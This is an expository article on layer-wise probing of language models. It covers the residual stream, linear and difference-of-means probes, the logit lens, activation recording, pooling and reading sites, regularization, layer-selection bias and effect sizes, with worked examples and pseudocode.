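# Layer-wise probing of language models: measuring what is represented at each depth

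## Layers, the residual stream and linear probes

Layer-wise probing is a way to study what information a language model holds at each stage of its computation. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of processing steps called layers. The small open model Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers record the numbers after every layer, fit a simple classifier called a probe to each set of recordings, and measure how well each probe recovers some property of the text, such as its word order or whether a statement in it is correct. They plot the probes' scores against layer number to compare properties within one model, or to compare a model with another one trained on its outputs.

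### From text to the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a vector of numbers learned during training, and the model's computation starts from the embeddings of the input tokens.

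The layers then modify these vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: the vector at one token can draw on the vectors at that token and at earlier ones, never on later ones. The feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on. Write $h_l$ for the vector at one token after layer $l$, with $h_0$ for the embedding. Then

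$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_{l+1} + f_{l+1},$$

where $a_{l+1}$ is the attention output of the next layer and $f_{l+1}$ its feed-forward output. The two parts run in sequence, so the feed-forward network takes $h_l + a_{l+1}$ as its input, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, spell out in their survey. (The equation leaves out a normalization step that rescales the vector before each part uses it.) The running vector $h$ is the *residual stream*, and its value at a particular layer and token is an activation.

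Applying the equation over and over gives a plain sum:

$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} (a_k + f_k).$$

After layer 20, the residual stream is the embedding plus forty contributions. Suppose layer 3 adds some vector $v$. That vector is still one of the terms at layer 20, so layer 21 can respond to it even if the seventeen layers in between did nothing to pass it along. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel between layers, in which information persists until a later layer deletes it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two trained models, found such channels in small subspaces of the stream, where the models represent certain features that later layers read out.

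A layer can delete information from the residual stream by adding its negative. If the stream contains $v$ and layer 15 adds $-v$, nothing at layer 20 can recover $v$ from that token's vector. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, and they suggest it happens because the stream is crowded. A feed-forward network typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model about a hundred neurons per dimension have already contributed. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) later documented erasure in a four-layer model. Information therefore persists by default, but any given piece of it may be erased.

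### Linear probes and directions

Researchers look for *directions* in the residual stream rather than individual coordinates. There is no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent, say, the truth of a statement, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. A direction is a vector with as many entries as the activation, and researchers use a dot product to compute the activation's extent along it, which is a single number.

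A *linear probe* does exactly this and adds a constant:

$$s = w \cdot h + b.$$

Here $w$ is the learned direction, $b$ is an offset, and $s$ is the score, whose sign determines the predicted class. In the most common version, logistic regression, the function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples, while the language model stays fixed.

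Finding a direction does not always require training. The *difference-of-means direction* is the mean activation on one class of inputs minus the mean on the other.

A toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream shows the arithmetic. Say that activations on true statements average $(4, 5)$ and activations on false ones average $(1, 1)$. The difference of means is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The midpoint between the two means is $(2.5, 3)$, and choosing $b = -3.9$ makes the score zero there. Now take two new activations:

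- For $h = (3, 5)$ the score is $1.8 + 4.0 - 3.9 = 1.9$, so the probe classifies the statement as true.
- For $h = (3, 1)$ the score is $1.8 + 0.8 - 3.9 = -1.3$, so the probe classifies it as false.

The first coordinate is 3 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Movement at right angles to $w$ doesn't affect the score. For example, moving from $(3, 5)$ to $(-1, 8)$ is a large change, but the score stays at 1.9. A real activation has 1,024 dimensions in Qwen3-0.6B and can have tens of thousands in the largest models. The calculation is the same, but there are vastly more directions that don't affect the score, and vastly more that a probe could fit.

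The difference of means and the trained probe can give different directions and different best layers. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, used both on Qwen3-0.6B to separate reasoning problems from factual questions. Both reached an AUC of 1.00, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 is chance. The best layer was 18 for the difference of means and 12 for the trained probe. However, a classifier that used only word statistics reached 0.99, and on a task this easy, which layer scores best is not very informative.

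A dot product takes very little compute compared with running a language model, so probes are practical as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This work informed the monitoring that Google DeepMind runs on the deployed product. The strongest of these probes are more complex than $w \cdot h + b$, but they too take their input from a single layer, in the middle of the model. Layer-wise probing instead fits a probe at *every* layer.

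### What a depth profile can show

The method comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer in several image models. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points, which measure temperature without affecting it. One of their models was ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last, and it rarely rose from one block to the next.

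Linear probes can become more accurate at later layers even though each layer computes its output from its input and so cannot add information about the photograph. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, which states that if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ carries no more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Alain and Bengio explain the rise in accuracy by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw digits of its image file. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the picture. Later layers similarly hold information in a more *usable* form, and linear readability is one measure of usability.

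In the original result, the probes predicted the same classes that ResNet-50 was trained to output, so training pushed the last layer towards making those classes linearly readable. This isn't the case for most properties that people probe for in language models, and probe accuracy for them often falls again before the last layer. In a small digit-recognition network, layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a rise in probe accuracy across layers does not prove that the model has learned anything about the property.

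A *depth profile* is a plot of a probe's score, or some other measure of effect, against layer. In a language model, it can reflect information appearing, becoming linearly readable, or fading.

A probe usually takes one token's vector as input, so it can find information at a later layer that was absent from an earlier one. For example, the embedding of a full stop is the same in every sentence. If a probe at layer 10 can predict from the full stop's vector whether the sentence was a complaint, attention must have moved that information from earlier tokens. The data processing inequality still holds for all the tokens' vectors taken together, but a single vector can gain information.

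Information already present at a token can become linearly readable at a later layer. In the two-dimensional toy example, suppose the positive examples sit at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and the negative ones at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The product of the two coordinates gives the class, but no straight line separates the classes, and because both have their mean at $(0, 0)$, there is no difference-of-means direction. If the next layer's feed-forward network computes the product and adds it along a new direction, a linear probe can then separate the classes perfectly. On the plot, this looks the same as new information arriving at the token, and a linear probe alone cannot distinguish the two.

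When probe accuracy falls at later layers, the model may have erased the information or re-encoded it in a form that the probe cannot decode. A change in the direction that encodes the information would not by itself lower accuracy, because at each layer researchers normally fit a new probe, which can learn the new direction.

Modern Greek allows both "Anna saw the dog" and "saw Anna the dog" with the same meaning. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) probed a Greek version of Llama, an open model with 32 layers, for which order a clause had. On tokens before the clause, the probe's accuracy stayed at chance at every layer because attention cannot draw on later tokens. On tokens from the clause onwards, accuracy was above chance from the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and fell back towards chance at the end.

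They then applied a probe trained on layers 20 to 31 to earlier layers, where its AUC fell below 0.5. The weights of the layer-by-layer probes also changed sign around layer 22. They conclude that the late layers recode word order rather than simply losing it. That may be right, but their probes used four summary statistics of the activations (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis), so word order could still be readable in the raw vectors at the top of the model. Their headline figure is that the transferred probe classified 99.3% of verb-first clauses as subject-first, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the probe classified almost every clause that way, including 98.0% of those that really were subject-first. The below-chance AUC is better evidence for a reversal.

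None of these events shows where the model uses the information. A probe can read a property perfectly at layer 12 even if the output depends on that property at layer 5, or not at all. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) separates observational techniques, which read the internal state, from interventional ones, which change an activation and measure the effect on the output. Probing is observational, so establishing that the model uses a property requires an intervention.

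### Relative depth

Layer 18 is well past the middle of a 28-layer model but less than a fifth of the way up a 96-layer one. To compare models, researchers divide the layer number by the total number of layers and call the result *relative depth*. The formula varies slightly. For example, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) counts layers from zero and divides by the total minus one, so the first layer is at 0 and the last at 1. It also warns that two layers at the same relative depth need not perform the same computation.

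How much the rescaling helps depends on the case. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) probed five models for whether an answer was correct. The best layers were 9 of 16, 18 of 28, 21 of 32, 18 of 26 and 22 of 32, all between 56% and 69% of the model's depth. These results agree closely, but the shallowest setting tried was a nominal 60%, so the study could not have found a much earlier optimum. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) plotted probe scores across the layers of seven models for a related property, hallucination. Its best layers were scattered from 9% in GPT-2 Small to 85% in Qwen2.5-7B, with one even lower reading that may be an artifact.

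The words "early", "middle" and "late" are even less precise. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) starts the late segment of the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B at layer 19. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) defines the middle phase as running from one quarter to three quarters of the way up a model, which would put layer 20 of Qwen3-0.6B in the middle. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) treats its three stages as a coarse description rather than as identified boundaries. A claim about "middle layers" is therefore hard to interpret without the layer numbers and the total number of layers.

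### The logit lens

The *logit lens*, the main alternative to probing, needs no labels and no training. A model produces its output by multiplying the final residual stream by an output matrix, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an intermediate layer, as if the later layers added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In one example, GPT-2 is partway through the word "autoregressive", and the prediction shifts from "autoreceptor" in the intermediate layers to the correct ending in later ones.

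The readout shows only what the output matrix can express as next-token scores, and it is often nonsense in the lower layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the readout from GPT-Neo-2.7B was not interpretable before layer 21. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, trains a small translation step for each layer, so it loses the advantage of needing no training.

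## Recording activations and fitting a probe at every layer

In a typical layer-wise probing study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) used 1,128 questions from educational datasets, each labeled with one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy. The taxonomy ranks tasks by cognitive demand, from remembering a fact to creating something new. They ran the questions through four open models with 32 to 36 layers, saved the residual stream at the final token after every layer, and trained a logistic regression on each layer to predict the level. Random guessing would be 16.7% accurate. The probes first reached 90% accuracy at layer 2 in Qwen3-4B, at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model built on it, and at layer 11 in Gemma 3 4B.

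Those layer numbers depend on the models and on which texts the researchers contrast, which token's activations they save, where inside the layer they read them, how they fit the direction, and how they choose which layer to report.

### Contrasting inputs and grouped splits

A probe can use any difference between its two sets of inputs. If the positive examples for "formal tone" are contracts and the negative ones are recipes, a probe can score well by detecting legal vocabulary. Matched pairs reduce this problem. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) builds them for seven of its 17 concepts by rewriting passages by rule, for example to remove hedging words. The two versions of a passage share a topic and source, and their lengths differ by at most 25 tokens. For the other ten concepts, such as academic tone, the two classes come from different sources, so there are more differences unrelated to the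 concept that a probe could use.

The next step is to hold some examples back for testing. A random split is not enough when the examples come in clusters. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues tested whether a model's activations encode the relevance of a passage to a search query (*LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, 2026). Their main test collection has 11,386 human-labelled query–passage pairs but only 54 queries. Under a random split, nearly every query would appear in both the training and the test set, and a probe could gain accuracy by learning that most passages for a particular query are relevant. They therefore assigned each query, with all its passages, to a single set.

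The definition of a cluster depends on the data. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) groups its examples by word, and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) groups them by medical fact. In matched-pair data, each pair is a cluster, so both versions belong in the same fold. Raimondi and Gabbrielli used stratified folds, which balance the six levels within each fold but don't ensure that similar questions stay together.

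Leakage usually inflates test accuracy, but splitting a matched pair between the training and test sets can lower it. Suppose the hedged version of a passage is in the training set and the plain version is in the test set. A probe that has partly memorized the passage will associate its content with the positive (hedged) class, so it will score the plain version too high, which lowers test accuracy.

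Grouping also shows how little independent data there is, since the 11,386 pairs come from only 54 queries and each test fold holds ten or eleven queries. On the main yes-or-no version of the task, the probes' agreement with human labels was around 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a standard deviation across folds of 0.065 to 0.105.

### Saving the vectors

Researchers usually record activations with *hooks*, small functions attached to components of the model. A hook runs whenever its component produces an output, so with a hook on every layer, one forward pass is enough to record activations from all of them.

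Storage is the main practical limit. Saving the residual stream of Qwen3-0.6B at all 28 layers, with four bytes per number, takes about 115 kilobytes per token. Ten thousand examples take 1.1 gigabytes if the researcher saves one token from each, and 460 gigabytes if each is 400 tokens long and the researcher saves them all. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) therefore reduced each text to one vector inside the hook, wrote the vectors to disk batch by batch, and then fitted the probes from the saved files.

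Layer numbers are easy to misread because conventions differ. Raimondi and Gabbrielli call the output of the first block layer 1. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, count from zero, so their layer 14 is the fifteenth block. Some software also includes the embedding in its list of layers, which shifts every index by one. A one-layer error is large when a property becomes readable within two or three layers.

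### Which token to read

Researchers most often probe the last token of the input. Attention draws only on earlier positions, so only the last token's vector can contain information from the entire text. *Monkey Jump* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning for many tasks at once, tested probes for the task label at layer 23. They were right 82–90% of the time on the final token and 47–57% on the token thirty places before the end.

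The alternative is to average over tokens. If a text has $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a mean-pooled linear probe computes

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b.$$

Because the probe is linear, averaging the token vectors and scoring the result gives the same number as averaging the token scores. Averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. If ten tokens out of a thousand each score 5 higher, the mean rises by 0.05. Kramár and colleagues had this problem with harmful requests inside long documents, and one of their solutions was to use the highest token score instead. However, a single odd token can then determine the result.

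*PoolBench* is the most systematic comparison of ways to reduce a passage to one vector. Agarwal tested 19 methods on 17 concepts and three models of seven to nine billion parameters. The last token reached a mean AUC of 0.764, and the best method, a form of averaging over windows, reached 0.780. The gap is small partly because six of the concepts were so easy that every method scored above 0.9. On the six concepts of medium difficulty, the window method led by 0.04 to 0.11. The last token also did markedly worse on one of the models, Mistral-7B.

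These results probably reflect the kind of text. Most of the passages are 300-to-500-token windows of running prose, so the last token is wherever the window ends, and nothing in the text prompts the model to summarize the concept there. Bernardelle and colleagues instead end their prompt with instructions to judge relevance, and they read the final token just before the answer. For short texts, the evidence is mixed. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token beat the maximum for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored sentences and found that the last token did better for environmental content, while the maximum did better for social and governance content.

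A researcher can also record activations at the first token of the answer, but a successful probe there supports a different claim from one at the last token of the prompt. At the last prompt token, the model has not yet produced any output, so a successful probe predicts the answer. At the first answer token, the activation vector also encodes the token the model has just chosen. If that token is "Yes", a probe for the model's verdict may only detect that word.

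### Where in the layer to read

Each layer offers several places to attach a hook, including its two normalization steps, one before attention and one before the feed-forward network. Write $r_{l+1} = h_l + a_{l+1}$ for the stream after attention and $N$ for the second normalization. The layer's output is then

$$h_{l+1} = r_{l+1} + \mathrm{FFN}\big(N(r_{l+1})\big).$$

Most studies read $h_{l+1}$, the residual stream after the layer. The feed-forward network receives the normalized stream $N(r_{l+1})$ as its input. In a common version, $N$ divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which removes differences in vector length between tokens, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight.

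In a November 2026 study, Odonnat and colleagues compared eight such reading sites at every depth. Their language experiments covered nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, with 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages and more than 54,000 probe fits. They averaged activations over the content tokens and used logistic regression for every probe. The best depth was between 50% and 70% of the way through all nine models, near 70% for the Qwen models and near 50% for the others. The best site was almost always the output of the second normalization and never the residual stream.

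The table gives mean accuracy in per cent for four of the models. The last column gives the best result from any combination of layer and site.

| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Second normalization, 60% depth | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
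| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Reading activations after the second normalization at 60% depth beat reading the last layer's residual stream by 2.4 points on average, and the best combination of site and depth gained up to 4.1. In eight of the nine models, most of the gain from the fixed 60% rule came from changing the site rather than the depth. A plausible reason is that tokens with long vectors dominate the average in the raw residual stream, while normalization gives all tokens similar weight.

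The rule is a sensible default for choosing features to classify text, but it is more limited as evidence about where models represent things. Odonnat and colleagues picked the site and depth after seeing test accuracy on these same models and tasks, so the 2.4-point figure is somewhat optimistic. The rule also failed to carry over to image models, where the best fixed choice was the activation inside the last layer's feed-forward network. That vector is usually longer than the residual stream vector, so a probe on it has more weights to fit, which may explain part of its advantage.

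A depth profile should use activations from the same site in every layer. Two studies may disagree by a few points or a few layers only because they attached their hooks at different sites.

### Probing what one layer adds

A probe on the residual stream cannot identify which layer produced the information it reads, because whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer erases it. Subtracting the stream before a layer from the stream after it isolates that layer's own contribution, the *residual update*:

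$$\Delta_{l+1} = h_{l+1} - h_l = a_{l+1} + f_{l+1}.$$

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, fitted probes to these updates to find where a model computes an abstract pattern. Their inputs are four-word sequences that follow one of six rules, such as ABBA, which both "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow. Each prompt contains two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of a third. They built the prompts from two vocabularies that share no words, trained the probe on one and tested it on the other, then swapped them. A probe that had learned to recognize particular words would fail this test.

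In Qwen3-8B, the rule probes were most accurate in the middle layers. As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of probes to identify the last visible word, and these did worse at the same depths. They conclude that the middle layers turn information about words into information about relations.

The transfer between vocabularies is good evidence that the middle layers' updates contain the rule. The evidence for a contrast with word identity is weaker. The word probes were trained and tested within one vocabulary, on activations compressed to at most 200 dimensions, so the two curves are not on a common scale. Each vocabulary also had only 120 prompts. Finally, word accuracy may fall because the middle layers do not add the word again, even though the copy from earlier layers is still in the residual stream.

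A probe on a layer's update can also score highly when the layer erases the property. Suppose the stream after layer 14 has a value of $+1$ along some direction for positive examples and $-1$ for negative ones, and layer 15 adds exactly the opposite. The value after layer 15 is then zero for both classes, so a probe on the stream is at chance, but a probe on the *update* separates the classes perfectly. A high score on an update therefore shows that the layer's output depends on the property, but distinguishing writing from erasing requires comparing the stream before and after the layer.

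### Fitting the direction

Before fitting, researchers usually standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers must come from the training examples alone, because otherwise information about the test set enters the probe. Let $x_i$ be the standardized activation for example $i$, $y_i$ its label (0 or 1), and $s_i = w \cdot x_i + b$ its score. Logistic regression picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimize

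$$\sum_i \left[\log(1 + e^{s_i}) - y_i s_i\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The bracketed term is the loss on one example. For a positive example it is 0.05 at a score of 3, 0.69 at a score of 0, and 3.05 at a score of $-3$, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The last term penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

The penalty matters because activations have so many dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate up to 1,025 examples under almost any assignment of labels, including a random one, so high training accuracy is not evidence that the activations represent the label. Without a penalty there would also be no best $w$, since scaling up a perfect separator always lowers the loss. Researchers try several penalties and keep the one that does best on validation data. Bernardelle and colleagues tried thirteen, from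 0.0001 to 100. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tried five, and also divided each example's loss by the number of examples from the same story so that long stories did not dominate the fit.

Ridge regression replaces the logistic cost with a squared error. With labels recoded as $\tilde{y}_i = \pm 1$ and the activations stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, it minimizes $\lVert Xw - \tilde{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, which has an exact solution:

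$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top \tilde{y}.$$

Ridge regression's predictions are linear in the labels, so a researcher can do the slow matrix computation once, without the labels, and reuse the result for any relabelling of the same texts. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has trained on benchmark questions, uses ridge regression for this reason.

The difference of means is simpler still, $w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, with nothing to tune. Sadeghi and Becker connect it to trained probes through a single family of directions:

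$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

$\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. When $\lambda$ is very large, $\Sigma$ hardly matters and the result is the difference of means. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the result becomes Fisher's linear discriminant if $\Sigma$ has an inverse. This discriminant gives less weight to directions in which examples of one class vary a lot. With balanced classes and centred activations, ridge regression also gives $w_\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty divided by the number of examples. Logistic regression falls outside this family, but it approaches Fisher's discriminant when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and data are plentiful.

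The difference of means and Fisher's discriminant can give very different directions. Suppose the class means differ by 2 in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second, and the standard deviations within each class are 4 and 0.5, with no correlation. The difference of means is $(2, 1)$, which mostly follows the first coordinate. Fisher's discriminant divides each entry by that coordinate's variance within each class, giving $(2/16,\ 1/0.25) = (0.125,\ 4)$, which almost entirely follows the second. The cosine between the two directions is 0.47. If the activations are normally distributed within each class, the difference of means reaches an AUC of 0.67 and the discriminant reaches 0.93.

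Correlated noise can lead a probe to give a large weight to a coordinate that contains no information about the property. Suppose the first coordinate is the property plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls a trained probe a *filter*, the direction from which the property is easiest to read, and the difference of means a *pattern*, the direction in which activations move when the property changes. The weights of a trained probe are therefore a poor guide to where in the activation the model stores something.

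In real models, logistic regression and the difference of means can find nearly the same direction or nearly orthogonal ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two methods for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. The mean cosine across layers was between 0.94 and 0.99 in three of the four cases and 0.80 in the fourth, honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicting instructions, the mean cosine was 0.07, although both directions separated the classes cleanly. This can happen because many directions in a space of thousands of dimensions can separate the same few hundred examples.

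The difference of means tends to be more stable than logistic weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its topics into halves and compared the directions from each half. For English text in one model, the two differences of means agreed at 0.86 and the two sets of logistic weights at 0.52. Stability can also help when the test data differ from the training data. In the medical study, the two methods had nearly equal AUC on most styles of writing, but on note-style text the AUC for the difference of means was 0.07 higher on average across four models.

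A trained probe is better for estimating how much information a linear model can recover from a layer. The difference of means is better for studying the direction itself, for instance to compare it between layers or models. If the two methods give very different depth profiles, as in Nabi's case, where the best layers were 12 and 18, the location of the peak depends partly on the method.

### Choosing a layer without inflating the result

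The best layer's score is biased upwards, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be one that noise has raised.

The size of the bias is easy to estimate. Take a model with 32 layers, none of which encodes the property, so that every true AUC is 0.5. Suppose each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.02, about what a test set of 420 positive and 420 negative examples gives. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 32 will on average be 2.07 standard errors above the truth:

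$$0.5 + 2.07 \times 0.02 \approx 0.54.$$

A researcher who treated that layer as the only one tested would see a result two standard errors above chance and might call it significant. In practice, neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and use the same test examples, so their errors are correlated. If this correlation is $\rho$ for every pair of layers, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which reduces it from 0.04 to 0.013 at $\rho = 0.9$.

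The bias from choosing a layer on test data varies widely between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings rather than text, found that it raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of 36 comparisons, a middle layer chosen on test data beat the last layer, but one chosen on validation data did worse than the last layer. *Character Information in Language Models* probed twelve layers per language model and found a bias of only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

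One reason the biases are small is that the profiles can be flat near the top. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best layers of each model differed by less than 0.015, and in Mistral 7B by 0.0006. Choosing a different layer among these barely changes the height of the peak, but its position is unreliable because a new sample of texts could easily put a different layer first. Such a profile therefore gives little evidence for a claim that the property "peaks at layer 17".

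The standard remedy is to fit the probes on a training set, choose the penalty and the layer on a separate validation set, and score the chosen probe once on a separate test set. Bernardelle and colleagues report both this result and what they call the oracle, the result of choosing the layer on the test set. The table shows agreement with human judges on a four-point relevance scale, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance and penalizes large misses more than small ones. The last column gives the scores for the relevance grades that the model itself wrote.

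| Model | Layer chosen on validation data | Layer chosen on test data | Model's written grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.395 | 0.410 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.439 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.443 | 0.454 | 0.419 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.322 | 0.359 | 0.255 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.393 | 0.420 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.321 | 0.349 | 0.242 |

They also ran two yes-or-no versions of the task. Over all eighteen combinations of model and task, the oracle's advantage averages 0.013 and never exceeds 0.037. Part of this advantage is luck on the test set, and part reflects a real loss from choosing the layer with limited validation data. The oracle would not have changed whether the probe or the written grade agreed better with the human judges in any of the eighteen combinations. Their finding that probes beat the written grades of Llama, Aya and Gemma therefore does not depend on how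 they chose the layer. Those three models graded more generously than the human judges. Aya, for example, gave the top grade to 37% of passages, while the judges gave it to 5.7%.

Choosing a layer on validation data reduces the risk of picking one that did well by luck, but the choice can still be wrong if those data differ from the data the probe will be used on. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applied a general validation procedure to several published probes on Llama 3.3 70B. For two of them, the procedure chose layers 4 and 5, which were weak or close to chance on most of the other tests, so the main results use layers 22 and 36 instead. The relevance study, which also trained probes in one of seven languages and tested them in another, found a milder version of the problem. Within a language, the best layers were concentrated late in the model, for several models in the last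 sixth. Across languages, agreement was lower and the best layers were spread over the whole upper half, so the best layer on English validation data may not be the best one for Swahili.

Researchers can also fix the layer in advance. Sadeghi and Becker chose a relative depth of about 0.44 before running their experiments. A later sweep over ten depths showed that the best layer's AUC was at most 0.004 higher, averaged over concepts. Agarwal chose among three candidate layers per model using only plain averaging on the training data, so that the choice would not favour whichever pooling method later performed best.

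Using a threshold is also a way of choosing a layer. Raimondi and Gabbrielli report layers 2, 4, 4 and 11 as the first to reach 90% accuracy, but where accuracy rises gradually, a threshold of 88% or 92% could give different layers. Selection bias arises when a researcher picks one layer from the curve and reports its accuracy as if no other layer had been a candidate. Plotting accuracy at every layer, with error bars, avoids this selection.

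### The procedure in pseudocode

The recipe below uses grouped five-fold cross-validation. It produces a depth profile and a separate headline score for a layer chosen without the test data.

```
given: texts x[i] with labels y[i] and groups g[i]; a model with L layers

# record once
for each text i:
    run the model on x[i] with a hook on every layer
    for l = 1..L:
        A[l][i] = activation at the chosen token and reading site

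# fit, select and score
divide the groups into 5 folds
for each fold k:
    test       = texts whose group is in fold k
    train, val = the remaining texts, again divided by group
    for l = 1..L:
        m, sd = mean and standard deviation of A[l] over train
        Z     = (A[l] - m) / sd
        for each penalty p:
            probe[l][p] = fit(Z[train], y[train], p)
            v[l][p]     = score(probe[l][p], Z[val], y[val])
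        best_p        = the p with the highest v[l][p]
        profile[k][l] = score(probe[l][best_p], Z[test], y[test])
        val_score[l]  = v[l][best_p]
    chosen[k]   = the l with the highest val_score[l]
    headline[k] = profile[k][chosen[k]]

plot   the mean and spread of profile[k][l] over k, against l
report the mean and spread of headline[k], and the layers in chosen
```

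## Measuring the size of an effect across layers

The vertical axis of a depth profile can show several quantities, and the choice can change the curve's shape. Most of them are effect sizes, which measure how strong a difference is. A significance test only checks whether chance could explain the difference, and with enough examples even a negligible effect is significant. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) copied activations from intact prompts into runs on corrupted ones, using 1,000 prompts of each kind. With that many pairs, any effect above about 0.06 standard deviations is significant. Restoring one group of attention heads had an effect of 0.30 standard deviations (p < 0.001), yet the model recovered almost none of the lost behaviour.

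| Measure | Quantity | What it ignores | Comparable between layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of examples classified correctly | Distance of each score from the threshold | Yes, until it nears 100% |
| AUC | Chance that a positive example outscores a negative one | The threshold, and the size of each gap | Yes, until it nears 1 |
| Cohen's d | Gap between class means, in standard deviations | The shape of the distributions | Yes, on held-out data |
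| Cosine similarity | Angle between two directions | Their lengths, and how activations vary | Only against a baseline for each layer |
| Behavioural change | Change in output after an intervention | Whether a probe can read the property | Only at comparable doses |

### Cohen's d, AUC and accuracy

A direction $w$ turns each activation into one score, so at every layer there are two groups of scores. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be their means and $s_1$ and $s_0$ their standard deviations. For groups of equal size, Cohen's d is

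$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_0^2}{2}}.$$

In terms of the activations, the numerator is $w \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. Doubling $w$, or doubling every activation, doubles both and leaves d unchanged. The probe's offset $b$ cancels. However, d does depend on the direction of $w$. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, d is 0.62 along the difference of means and 2.06 along Fisher's discriminant.

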